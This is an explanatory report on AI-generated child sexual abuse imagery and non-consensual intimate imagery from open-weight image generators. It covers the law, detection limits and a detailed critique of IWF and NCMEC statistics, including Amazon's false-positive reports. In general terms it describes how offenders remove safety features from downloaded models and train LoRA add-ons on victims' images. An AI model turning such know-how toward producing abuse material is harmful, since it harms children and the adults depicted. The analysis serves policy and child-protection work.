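# Open-weight image generators and sexual abuse imagery: how much has been found, and what detection can and cannot do

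## What is an open-weight image generator, and which images are at issue?

An image generator is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Some companies keep their generators on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet. Others publish the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it at home. Engineers call these published models open-weight.

People use image generators for research, design and amusement, but some also use them to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). CSAM means images or videos that show the sexual abuse of a child. NCII means real or fake intimate images of an identifiable adult, made or shared without that adult's consent. Several organisations now publish counts of this material. Interpreting those counts requires some knowledge of how the generators work and more knowledge of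 the law.

Most current generators are diffusion models, which are trained on captioned pictures, often billions of them. The training program adds random noise to a picture and has the model estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The program then measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next estimate slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A model may have billions of weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and the software to run it has the complete generator.

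Making a picture reverses this process. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the steps. The software breaks the user's request, or prompt, into small pieces, and the model matches these to visual concepts from its training. The model then starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, bringing the picture closer to the meaning of the prompt with each step.

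The weights store something closer to a stock of concepts than a collection of the training pictures. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, cite an experiment that looked for near copies of 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated training images and found 109. A model can also combine concepts that never appeared together in its training data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, showed this with a harmless example. They trained models on pictures of blonde people and, separately, on pictures of people in glasses. Given enough training data, the models could produce blonde people in glasses, although the training data contained no such pictures. A model whose training data held no abusive images may therefore still be able to produce them if the data included both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography and nothing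 stops the model from combining the two.

### Hosted services and downloaded weights

With a hosted service, the user types a request into a website or an app, and the company's computers generate the picture and send back only the finished image. The company can log the request, refuse it, scan the picture before releasing it and close the user's account. When its engineers find a weakness, they can change the model on the server, and every user gets the new version at once. In the United States, a platform that becomes aware of CSAM must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs.

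None of this works for weights on someone else's computer, where the developer does not see the prompts or the pictures. Some developers ask for contact details and agreement to a use policy before a download, but Mai and colleagues point out that this only records who obtained the model and does not enforce the policy afterwards. Users can remove the model's safety features, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues conclude that no central authority can restrict its use from then on. A developer can take the file down and publish a safer successor, but existing copies still work. Many older models, whose developers never filtered CSAM out of the training data, remain easy to find. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, describes open models as offenders' tool of choice.

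"Hosted" describes where a model runs, so an open-weight model can be hosted too. Anyone can put one on a server and sell access to it. The operator could then monitor what customers ask for, but may not. Hosted services are therefore not always safe, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe some with loose moderation and some that don't filter their output at all.

### Changing a released model

Downloaded weights are also easy to alter by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples so that its pictures resemble them. The examples might share a drawing style, a product or a face. Users don't have to repeat the original training, which accounts for nearly all the cost.

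The most important method here is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that modifies their effect. An ordinary home computer can train the add-on from a small number of images. The add-on, also called a LoRA, is a file that its maker can share separately from the model. Many LoRAs are innocuous, but the same method can specialise a general-purpose model to produce CSAM or NCII.

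Training a capable image generator from scratch takes an organisation with a great deal of money, but one person can adapt an existing model into a specialised one. Anyone who later receives the file can use it without repeating that work. The IWF adds that LoRAs run entirely offline, so removing one from a website does not affect the copies people have already downloaded.

### The images at issue

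CSAM and NCII involve much of the same technology, but the law defines them differently. Consent is never relevant to CSAM, and the most widely accepted international definition of a child is anyone under 18. Some legal definitions of CSAM also include entirely invented images that show no real child. NCII must depict a real, identifiable person, so an explicit image of an adult who does not exist is not NCII.

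Mai and colleagues found that existing guidance does not specify how closely a generated image must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable, or which features may determine this. A face swap carries over a real person's likeness by design, but it is much less clear whether someone is identifiable when a fully generated face happens to look like them.

Nudification is the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude. The result is NCII if the person is an adult and CSAM if the person is a child, so nudification is a technique rather than a third legal category. British statute calls tools that do this to adults "purported intimate image generators", and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the new offences.

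AI CSAM is CSAM made wholly or partly with generative AI. It can arise in three ways, which involve real children to different degrees.

A wholly synthetic image is generated entirely by the model and may not depict any particular child. People who suggest that AI CSAM has no victim usually have this case in mind. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the suggestion, arguing among other things that such images may normalise abuse and draw people into offending. Police also have to search seized and reported material for children who are in danger now, and every convincing synthetic image adds to that material, whatever its effect on viewers.

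Offenders make other images by using AI to alter a photograph of a real child, including through nudification and face-swapping. The photograph may be innocent, in which case a child whom nobody has abused in person becomes the subject of abuse imagery. Or it may be an existing abuse image that the offender makes more severe.

The remaining method uses a model that someone has trained on images of a known victim. The results show a real, recognisable child, though they are not based on any single photograph, and the model can produce new images of that child indefinitely. The IWF describes a survivor it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser exploited her between the ages of three and eight and recorded it. The images have circulated widely ever since, and IWF analysts have found free, downloadable LoRAs that offenders trained on them.

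A finished picture does not always show which of these routes produced it. Kale and colleagues warn that when real abuse images are partly edited, it is hard to tell whether the material shows ongoing abuse, a victim whom police have already rescued, or a fabrication. An American prosecutor may still have to establish something about an image's origin that a British prosecutor can ignore. In a 2002 ruling summarised by Mai and colleagues, the US Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to wholly synthetic images, except obscene ones and those showing an identifiable real child.

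### The photograph test in UK law

British law instead goes by what the image looks like. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and also "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, tells its lawyers in *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* that they should prosecute an image as a photograph if it would look like one when printed. Because an invented person has no date of birth, the law judges age by appearance too. An image counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even where some of the physical features are adult.

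Images that fail the test, such as cartoons, drawings and obvious computer graphics, come under section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, which makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. While a photograph or pseudo-photograph need only be indecent, a prohibited image must be pornographic, have content of a kind that the Act lists, and be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". The same scene could therefore be criminal in a photographic style but lawful as a cartoon.

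According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the IWF adds images realistic enough to pass for photographs to the same lists of web addresses and digital fingerprints as real abuse photographs, and puts prohibited images on a separate list. In 2025 its analysts classed 4,586 AI-generated images as realistic and 81 as prohibited. The figure of 81 does not measure how much non-photographic material exists, since it could be low because little of that material reaches the hotline or because little of it meets the higher threshold. Prohibited images do not receive severity grades, which run from Category A (the most severe) to Category C.

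Because a realistic image is judged by its appearance, an analyst can classify it as illegal and have it removed without knowing whether a camera or a model produced it. The analyst needs to know its origin only to count it as AI-generated.

### Who may look

Very few people may lawfully do this work. In England and Wales, the offence of "making" an indecent image of a child can include downloading one or opening an email attachment that contains one, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. The "legitimate reason" defence, which an academic researcher might hope to use, covers possessing and distributing images but not making them. Police officers, prosecutors and the intelligence services have a separate defence, but they must prove that making the image was necessary for their work. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a defence for its online safety duties.

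Hotlines are therefore an important source of figures. They have legal authority to receive and assess reports of CSAM and to seek its removal. NCMEC does this in the United States and the IWF in Britain. Both hold abuse material lawfully and turn it into hashes, digital fingerprints that let a company recognise a known file without possessing a copy. They also help police to investigate and to identify victims. The IWF is one of the few hotlines that also have the power to search for material on their own initiative.

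Kale and colleagues set out who may do what, mainly from the standpoint of US law:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

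Companies have only narrow exceptions. In certain cases, a company may derive numerical summaries from CSAM it has detected on its own platform and use them to train a detection system. It must partner with a hotline or the police to access the images directly. Hotlines can give other institutions limited, secure access to material for building detection tools.

The category in the bottom row of the table is the hardest to test for. A company can check whether its model will write a convincing fraudulent email by asking for one, but it cannot lawfully check for CSAM that way. Hotlines, which know the material best, may not generate it either. Police are allowed to, but Kale and colleagues note that they can lack the budget or technical skill to assess AI models. According to the Home Office's factsheet, Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides a defence under which ministers can authorise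 organisations to test models, but the defence was not yet in operation as of November 2026.

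## How much AI-generated child abuse imagery has the Internet Watch Foundation found?

The IWF has counted AI CSAM in two ways. In 2023 and again in 2024, its analysts counted the AI images that users had posted in one month on a single dark-web forum. The dark web is the part of the internet that people reach with software that conceals their identity and location. The IWF also publishes yearly totals of the AI material that its hotline deals with in its ordinary work. These totals exclude the forum studies.

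### One forum in September 2023

The Internet Watch Foundation's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) examined a forum devoted to CSAM, where users posted 20,254 AI-generated images in September 2023. Analysts excluded 9,146 of these because they showed no children or were clearly not criminal, which left 11,108 to assess. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing them in early October, or about 28 seconds per image.

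They judged 2,978 of the images criminal under British law. Of those, 2,562 (86%) were realistic enough to count as pseudo-photographs, and the other 416 were prohibited images. The criminal images made up 27% of the images assessed and 15% of all the AI images that users posted to the forum that month.

Twenty-eight seconds is a short time to decide whether a picture shows a child, is indecent and could pass for a photograph. But much of the material came in large batches from the same few people, which probably made it quicker to judge.

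Most of the AI images that analysts assessed from the forum were not criminal. More than half of the 8,130 images they ruled out did show children, but no sexual activity. The IWF expects that police would classify most of these as borderline material, although they fell below the threshold at which the hotline can act. In another 390 images, the analysts could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. They excluded those too, so the criminal total of 2,978 is a strict count.

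The study is a nearly complete count of one forum in one month. It showed that a few regular contributors could supply a forum with thousands of criminal images in that time, most of them realistic, when AI material was still a very small part of the hotline's daily work. The findings are harder to generalise. The IWF notes that this forum's users leaned towards less severe imagery and towards images of girls, who appeared in 99.6% of the realistic criminal images. Because a few people posted so much of the material, one prolific user with different preferences could have changed the percentages considerably. Multiplying the total by the number of similar forums would also be misleading, since AI images were a small part of what most of them held.

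Analysts put 22% of the study's realistic criminal images in Category A, the most severe, and 56% in Category C, compared with 20% and 54% of all the criminal content the IWF found in 2022. The IWF concluded that AI CSAM resembled the wider body of abuse material in severity, although some people had suggested it was unusually extreme. But the images came from a forum whose users were known to prefer milder imagery, so the close match could be a coincidence.

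### The follow-up in spring 2024

The IWF published a second study, *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024), in July. Analysts again reviewed 30 days of posts on a dark-web forum, this time in March and April, and found 3,512 criminal AI images and videos, according to the IWF's *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online* (2024). That was 18% more than in 2023.

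The total number of AI images seems to have fallen. MSPoweruser's *UK anti-child porn organization reports surge in porn AI deepfakes* (2024) puts it at just over 12,000, about 40% below the 2023 figure. If both numbers are right, the criminal share of the forum's AI images roughly doubled, from 15% to nearly 30%. The comparison is loose, however, because the 2024 figure covers "new" images and the 2023 total may have included reposted ones.

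The IWF says that 90% of the AI images its analysts assessed in 2024 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. The nearest equivalent figure for 2023 is 86%, counting only criminal images, so any increase in realism was small.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* reports that analysts found nine deepfake videos on the forum, after finding none in 2023. In a deepfake, software typically puts one person's face onto another person in existing footage. Fully synthetic videos also existed by then, but they flickered and moved so unnaturally that analysts could easily tell them from real footage.

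### The yearly totals

The hotline ordinarily handles reports, which the Internet Watch Foundation says may contain web addresses, images, videos or a method of reaching abuse material. A single report may therefore lead to one image or to many. Because the number of reports can rise while the number of images or videos falls, or the reverse, the table lists them separately.

| Period | Reports with realistic AI imagery | Realistic still images | Realistic videos | Prohibited images and videos |
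|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,050 | 13 | 581 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 82 |
| January to June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – | – |

The 2023 figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)'s summary of that year, when analysts also acted on nine reports of prohibited AI images. For 2024, the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* gives a combined total of 7,063 realistic images and videos, or about 7,050 still images after subtracting the 13 videos. The 2025 figures come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and its companion page on still images. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the 2026 figure, which it says covers still images only. A dash marks a gap in the series.

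Reports rose by 360% in 2024 and by 154% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported a 400% increase: the IWF had recorded AI material on 210 webpages in the first half of that year, against 42 in the first half of 2024. If these webpages are the same unit as the yearly reports, the half-yearly counts from early 2024 to late 2025 are 42, 151, 210 and 281. The steepest rise would then have come in late 2024, with fast but fairly even growth since. The 400% figure was so large mainly because the count for the first half of 2024 was so low.

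### Fewer still images and many more videos

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found a record 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its March 2026 announcement, *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*. The 2024 total was 7,063. The increase came entirely from videos, which rose from 13 to 3,443, while still images fell by about 35%, from roughly 7,050 to 4,586.

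The IWF's page on AI material suggests that the fall may have come from people switching from still images to video after developers released several open-source video models in 2025. The IWF doesn't record this switch, but its analysts say they have seen it. The page also notes that the totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports, so some of the fall may reflect a change in searching. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

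The average number of images and videos per report with realistic AI imagery fell from 37 in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Analysts found AI material in many more places but less of it in each, which could happen if a few very large collections made up much of the 2024 total.

The rise in videos is real, but the IWF's figure of 26,385% means little because it is based on only 13 videos in 2024. Had analysts found 20 that year, the increase would have been about 17,100%. The half-yearly counts are more informative. Analysts found two AI videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges for loophole to be closed in proposed EU laws* (2025). The yearly totals imply about 11 in the second half of 2024 and 2,157 in the second half of 2025. The half-yearly count therefore rose from almost nothing to more than a thousand within about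 six months, and then by a further two-thirds.

Analysts put 65% of these videos in Category A, the most severe, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that were not AI-generated. The IWF takes this as a sign that offenders use AI to make more extreme material. But the share was 78% in the first half of 2025, which implies about 57% in the second half. A swing that large suggests that the result depends partly on whose collections the analysts happened to find. AI-generated still images were more likely than other abuse images to fall into the most and least severe categories, and less likely to fall in the middle. In 2025, 23% of them were in Category A, against 15% of other images, and 64% were in Category C, the least severe, against 50%.

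The IWF publishes many of these figures alongside calls for new laws, including compulsory safety testing of models before release. This is a reason to check what total each percentage is based on, though it doesn't make the IWF's assessments less reliable.

### The first half of 2026 and the changing total for 2025

The number of still images then rose again. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 6,310 realistic AI images in the first six months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that some showed children under two. Press coverage described this as a 40% increase.

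The comparison is with an unusually low year, and the half-year figure of 6,310 is still below the roughly 7,050 that analysts found in all of 2024. A fairer comparison is with half of each yearly total, which puts the pace in early 2026 at about 2.8 times the 2025 average and 1.8 times the 2024 average. This rapid growth casts doubt on the idea that offenders had permanently moved from still images to video. Without a video count for the same six months, it is impossible to say whether both are now rising.

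Pandey gives the 2025 total as 4,512 still images, 74 fewer than the 4,586 the IWF had published earlier. The reported 40% increase matches the lower total. Measured against 4,586, the increase would be 38%.

Pandey doesn't explain the difference. The 180 "grids" (single files made up of several smaller pictures) in the 2025 total can't account for it, because leaving them all out would give 4,406. The IWF most likely corrected its records, perhaps by removing duplicates or reassessing some files. Other totals have shifted slightly too. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels* (2026), published in January, reported 3,440 videos for 2025, and by March the number was 3,443. The IWF's later two-year total of 15,036 images and videos implies 7,007 for 2024 instead of the original 7,063. All these changes are smaller than 2%,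 so they don't affect the trends.

### A small share of all abuse imagery

In 2025 the IWF recorded 449,298 images as showing child sexual abuse. Analysts identified 4,586 of them (1%) as AI-generated.

The share was higher for video. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Executive Summary IWF Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) gives a total of 63,682 criminal videos, of which the 3,443 AI videos would be 5.4%. It also gives 311,610 confirmed reports, of which the 491 with realistic AI imagery are less than 0.2%. The share of reports is much lower partly because AI images and videos tend to appear in bulk.

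The 1% figure is a share of the images that analysts recorded, not of all abuse imagery in existence. According to the executive summary, the IWF's findings should not be read as a measure of global prevalence.

### How an image enters the count

The yearly totals include only images that someone reported to the hotline or that an analyst found. Reports come from the public, companies, police forces, and hotlines in other countries.

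Between April and September 2024, the hotline acted on 74 reports of AI material. Members of the public sent in 58 of them and analysts found the other 16, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Public exposure to 'chilling' AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases*. All but one of the 74 led to the open web, the part of the internet that anyone can reach with an ordinary browser. The forum studies had found thousands of criminal images on the dark web, so the yearly reports and the forum studies largely covered different parts of the internet.

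Only 12% of the reports that outsiders sent to the IWF in 2022, across all subjects, led to action. Some pages disappear before an analyst can check them, so when the IWF reviewed its early AI reports in October 2023, it could say only that between 93 and 104 of them had contained AI content. Only 15 contained AI imagery that the hotline could act on.

The analyst then applies the legal tests and, if the image is realistic, grades its severity. The total excludes borderline cases, as the forum study did. Images of older teenagers are especially difficult to assess because analysts may need police or another trusted organisation to confirm the person's age.

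Finally, analysts decide whether to label the image as AI-generated. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, they do this only if the image's source or its metadata (information stored in the file) indicates that AI was used. Euronews' *'Infinite violations'* (2026) lists slightly different signs: obvious mistakes in the picture, a victim's statement that it is AI-generated, and information from its creator about how AI was used. The IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, says analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never took place.

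Most of these signs depend on information from outside the picture, such as whether it was posted in a forum's AI section. If someone copies the same image to an ordinary website without the metadata, an analyst may have no reason to suspect AI and will record it as a photograph. The hotline will still seek its removal, but the AI total won't include it. Someone could also post a real photograph and claim that a model made it, which could lead to the opposite error. The IWF gives no estimate for either error.

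In 2025 the IWF recorded about 444,700 abuse images without an AI label. If just 1% of them were AI-generated, the true number of AI images would be almost twice the published number.

### What pushes the totals up or down

The IWF's AI figures depend directly on where it searches. In 2023 the IWF said that its analysts mostly searched where they expected large amounts of real abuse imagery, and that it could raise its AI figures by sending them to places known for AI material. The hotline acted on 51 reports of criminal AI imagery in all of 2023, while the forum study, which deliberately targeted one forum, found 2,978 criminal images from a single month. A rise in the yearly totals may therefore mean that offenders are making more, that the public is reporting more or that analysts are searching in different places.

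Image totals do not indicate how many children appear in the images or how many people made them, because one person with a working model can quickly produce hundreds of variations on a picture. The IWF noted in 2023 that AI CSAM was more likely than almost any other kind to appear in bulk, and it has also found large sets that show the same child. Repetition affects the age statistics too. In 2025, 44% of AI images showed children who appeared to be between seven and ten, but some of those children may appear many times.

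Other counting rules, by contrast, lower the total. A grid counts as one image however many pictures it contains. A video counts once regardless of length, and Euronews mentions one that runs for 30 minutes. As offenders move from short clips to longer films, the number of videos will understate the growth in footage.

Better image quality can both raise and lower the published count of realistic AI images. It raises the count when an image that would once have looked like computer graphics, and so been classed as prohibited at most, now passes for a photograph. This may help to explain why prohibited AI material fell from 581 items in 2024 to 82 in 2025, although a change in what people reported could also have caused the fall. Better quality lowers the count when analysts cannot tell that a realistic image is AI-generated. They used to look for an overly polished finish, but the IWF says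 this stopped being a dependable sign in 2025, when many AI images were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. The lowering effect is likely to grow, because few images are left in the prohibited class to be reclassified, while there is no such limit on the number that analysts could mistake for real photographs.

The IWF is allowed to investigate publicly accessible parts of the internet, but not peer-to-peer networks, end-to-end encrypted chats or most material behind a paywall, which are matters for the police. The paywall restriction has become more important as AI CSAM has become commercial. In 2025 analysts identified subscription services that let customers generate their own images, and the IWF can count those images only if they appear somewhere it is allowed to investigate.

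The largest gap in official counts may be material that nobody shares. A person who runs a downloaded model at home can generate images without uploading them, and those images will be counted only if police seize the computer or the person later shares them.

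## What do the US CyberTipline's figures count?

The CyberTipline's totals consist mostly of reports from companies, which can send them automatically before anyone has looked at the material. In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports about all forms of child sexual exploitation, and all but about 170,000 came from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The IWF, by contrast, counts only images that its analysts have looked at and judged criminal.

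### Who must report, and what one report is

US companies must by law report the CSAM they become aware of. Since 2024 this duty has also covered child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means communicating with a child to commit a sexual offence. Companies have more choice about whether to look for known material. NCMEC shares its hashes with companies that volunteer to use them, and 78 had signed up by the end of 2025.

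More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 sent any reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. One large company can change the total considerably by starting to scan its files or changing how it scans them. The totals also don't measure crime in the United States, since 77% of the 2025 reports concerned users in other countries.

Each report describes an incident, which may involve many images or none. Under NCMEC's guidelines, a company can attach images, videos and other files, along with details of the suspected offender and the child. Companies attached 61.8 million files to their 2025 reports, nearly three per report on average. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique.

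The number of files per report can also change quickly within one company. According to TechStory, OpenAI sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. The number of reports grew 79-fold, while the amount of content they covered grew 23-fold.

NCMEC also sorts reports by how useful they are to police. A "referral" contains enough information for police to act on, usually including user details, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report contains too little, or concerns a viral image that companies have already reported many times. Both kinds count equally towards the yearly total.

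### The "Generative AI" box

NCMEC has tracked reports linked to generative AI since January 2023. It counted 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Its original total for 2025 was 1.5 million.

The CyberTipline's reporting form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick for several different reasons. The form's technical documentation says that the mark means a file contains content "believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, describes how companies use the box, drawing on interviews with AI companies, other online services and NCMEC. A company may tick it because a user made an image with AI, typed a request for one, or tried to upload a known abuse image as part of a request. It may also tick it because it found a known abuse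 photograph in the data it was collecting to train a model. A text field lets the company explain which it means, but many reports leave this unclear.

In October 2023, NCMEC added the option to flag files as AI-generated. Companies couldn't use it for the first nine months of the series, so the 4,700 reports from 2023 are probably an undercount, which would make later growth look larger than it was.

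### How a scan of training data became a flood of AI images

Amazon was already scanning its training data for known CSAM in 2024. It reported what it found through a separate account, Amazon AI Services, filing 30,759 reports that year and more than a million in 2025.

The increase became public in July 2025, when *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them and OpenAI about 75,000. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that the newspaper's headline described AI-generated abuse images as flooding the internet. A day later, the newspaper issued a correction saying that the total also included attempts to create such images. The correction didn't mention training data, the source of most of the reports.

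In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gave a somewhat lower total of 440,419 for the same six months. The total for the first half of 2024 was 6,835. The announcement correctly described these as reports of generative AI "related to child sexual exploitation", but it did not break them down or mention Amazon. A senior NCMEC official said the statistics in the announcement represented children experiencing "unthinkable harm". Pfefferkorn notes that a press release for a Senate bill cited the *Times* article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

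Bloomberg explained the increase in January 2026, in an article that also appeared in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon's software had compared training data with hashes of known abuse images of real children, and the company had removed the matching files before training its models. About 99.97% of the reports came from scans of "non-proprietary" training data, which includes material from the public web.

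The spokesperson added that Amazon had deliberately set the scan to be over-inclusive, which produced many false positives because files could match without being the same image. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of this only the week before. Her letter had at first described all 380,000 reports as matches to known CSAM. On 30 January she added an update saying that many seemed not to involve CSAM.

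Police could do little with the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that they contained almost nothing about where the material came from or whether it was still online. The spokesperson said Amazon did not have these details because of how it had obtained the data. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), an Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to collect or keep information about the content or the user.

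In a letter of 22 April 2026 to Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, Amazon (2026) said that it had then had people review all 1,098,047 reports from its AI Services account. It confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, about one in 250, and retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives. If the rate was the same throughout the year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports behind the 2025 headlines concerned actual abuse material, and none of it was AI-generated.

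Amazon did the review itself, and a company has an obvious interest in finding little abuse material in its training data. NCMEC could not have checked the original reports because they included neither the files nor their hashes. Amazon gave NCMEC web addresses for confirmed material where it could find them, although it had said in January that it lacked the data for an actionable report. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), by August 2026 Amazon's staff were checking matches on public web data before reporting them, and its reports included the files and their sources.

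### Would a better form have prevented the mistake?

Pfefferkorn criticises Amazon for sending so many useless reports, but she also blames the form, which NCMEC controls. NCMEC had told her research team in February 2025 that companies meant different things by ticking the box. She argues that the form should let companies easily state exactly what part AI played, so that reports of known photographs in training data can be told apart from reports of newly generated images.

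NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to modernise the reporting system and allow more detailed reports. It also said that even a well-designed form depends on what companies enter, which is almost entirely up to them, and that Amazon had chosen not to give detail.

Amazon knew that the reports came from scanning data for AI projects, because it had created the account for that purpose. A separate checkbox for training data would have been enough to keep these reports out of any count of AI-generated images, though NCMEC is right that a new form could not have supplied the missing files or revealed the false positives. Amazon could also have stated the source in the existing text field, and NCMEC could have warned readers in September that the total combined very different things.

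Kale and colleagues repeat the misreading in a 2026 paper in the proceedings of a major machine-learning conference. They write that NCMEC received more than 440,000 reports "of AI-generated material" in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in "2023-2024". The smaller number is probably NCMEC's figure of 6,835 for the first half of 2024 alone, since its totals for 2023 and 2024 add up to about 71,700. The paper's main argument, about legal obstacles to safety research, does not depend on either number.

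### The 400,000 reports that did not come from Amazon

NCMEC first broke down the 2025 reports in *The Work Never Stops*, published on 31 March 2026. By August, it had replaced the 1.5 million total on its website with "more than 400,000" and removed the entry for Amazon, as the current version of its *Generative AI (GAI)* page shows. The only other change was to the number of reports with too little information.

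| What the reports concerned | Figure in spring 2026 | Figure by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | Left out |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate AI CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
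| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Sum of the rows | about 1.43 million | about 397,000 |
| Total given by NCMEC | 1.5 million | more than 400,000 |

The categories in the spring figures add up to about 70,000 less than the total. In the later version, the group of reports with too little information grew by roughly that amount, so the categories now almost add up to the total. NCMEC doesn't explain the change, but most likely it moved previously uncategorized reports into that group. If so, the 133,000 and 200,000 figures both describe 2025, and the increase doesn't mean that new reports arrived.

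NCMEC therefore cannot say what part AI played in about half of the remaining reports. The 12,000 training-data reports probably mostly concern existing CSAM, as Amazon's confirmed matches did. A little over 7,000 reports, less than 2% of the total, concern users generating or possessing AI CSAM, the category closest to what most people would understand by a report of AI CSAM.

In its annual report, NCMEC gives a much larger number, more than 182,000 reports involving offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI CSAM. This is the sum of three categories in the table: 7,000 reports of generation or possession, 30,000 of attempts with an uploaded file and a prompt, and 145,000 of using AI on an existing abuse file. The last category makes up 80% of the total and is the hardest to interpret.

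NCMEC says on its website that these users employed AI to "engage or alter" a CSAM file, which could mean altering the file or only uploading it to a chatbot. The March announcement describes the same reports more narrowly, as cases of altering or manipulating files. NCMEC does not say how many times an AI tool returned a new image. A company might have blocked the request and reported the upload. The upload would still be a serious offence, but it would not add a new abuse image to those in circulation.

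But some corrections of the Amazon story went too far. Pfefferkorn wrote in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI CSAM and that there were very few reports of it, and Techdirt drew a similar conclusion. Both relied on McNulty's remark to Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, which was the subject of that part of the article. NCMEC's later breakdown gives about 400,000 reports from sources other than Amazon, six times the total from all sources in 2024.

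Some of these reports came from companies that run their own AI services. X.AI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation in 2025. More than 90% originally had too little user information for police to act on, and X.AI resubmitted its reports with more detail after NCMEC complained. If NCMEC counted the resubmissions as new reports, they would have inflated the total. The CyberTipline is much more likely to receive reports about misuse of hosted services like these than about misuse of downloaded models.

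### Childlight's figure of 8,400%

In November 2026 the Childlight Global Child Safety Institute announced that AI-linked reports had risen by more than 8,400% in two years. The figure comes from its *Into the Light Index 2026*, which compares NCMEC's 4,700 reports in 2023 with the more than 400,000 in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Childlight used the corrected 2025 total; the original total of 1.5 million would have given an increase of about 31,800%.

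The calculation is correct, and Amazon's false positives do not explain the result. It shows that NCMEC received about 85 times as many AI-linked reports in 2025 as in 2023, not that 85 times as many people made AI CSAM or that 85 times as many children appeared in it. Childlight itself warns that changes in reporting can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated images. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) adds that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

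The percentage is especially large because it is measured against the 2023 total, which is probably an undercount. The comparison covers only one US reporting system, although Childlight's index uses data from countries with about 63% of the world's children.

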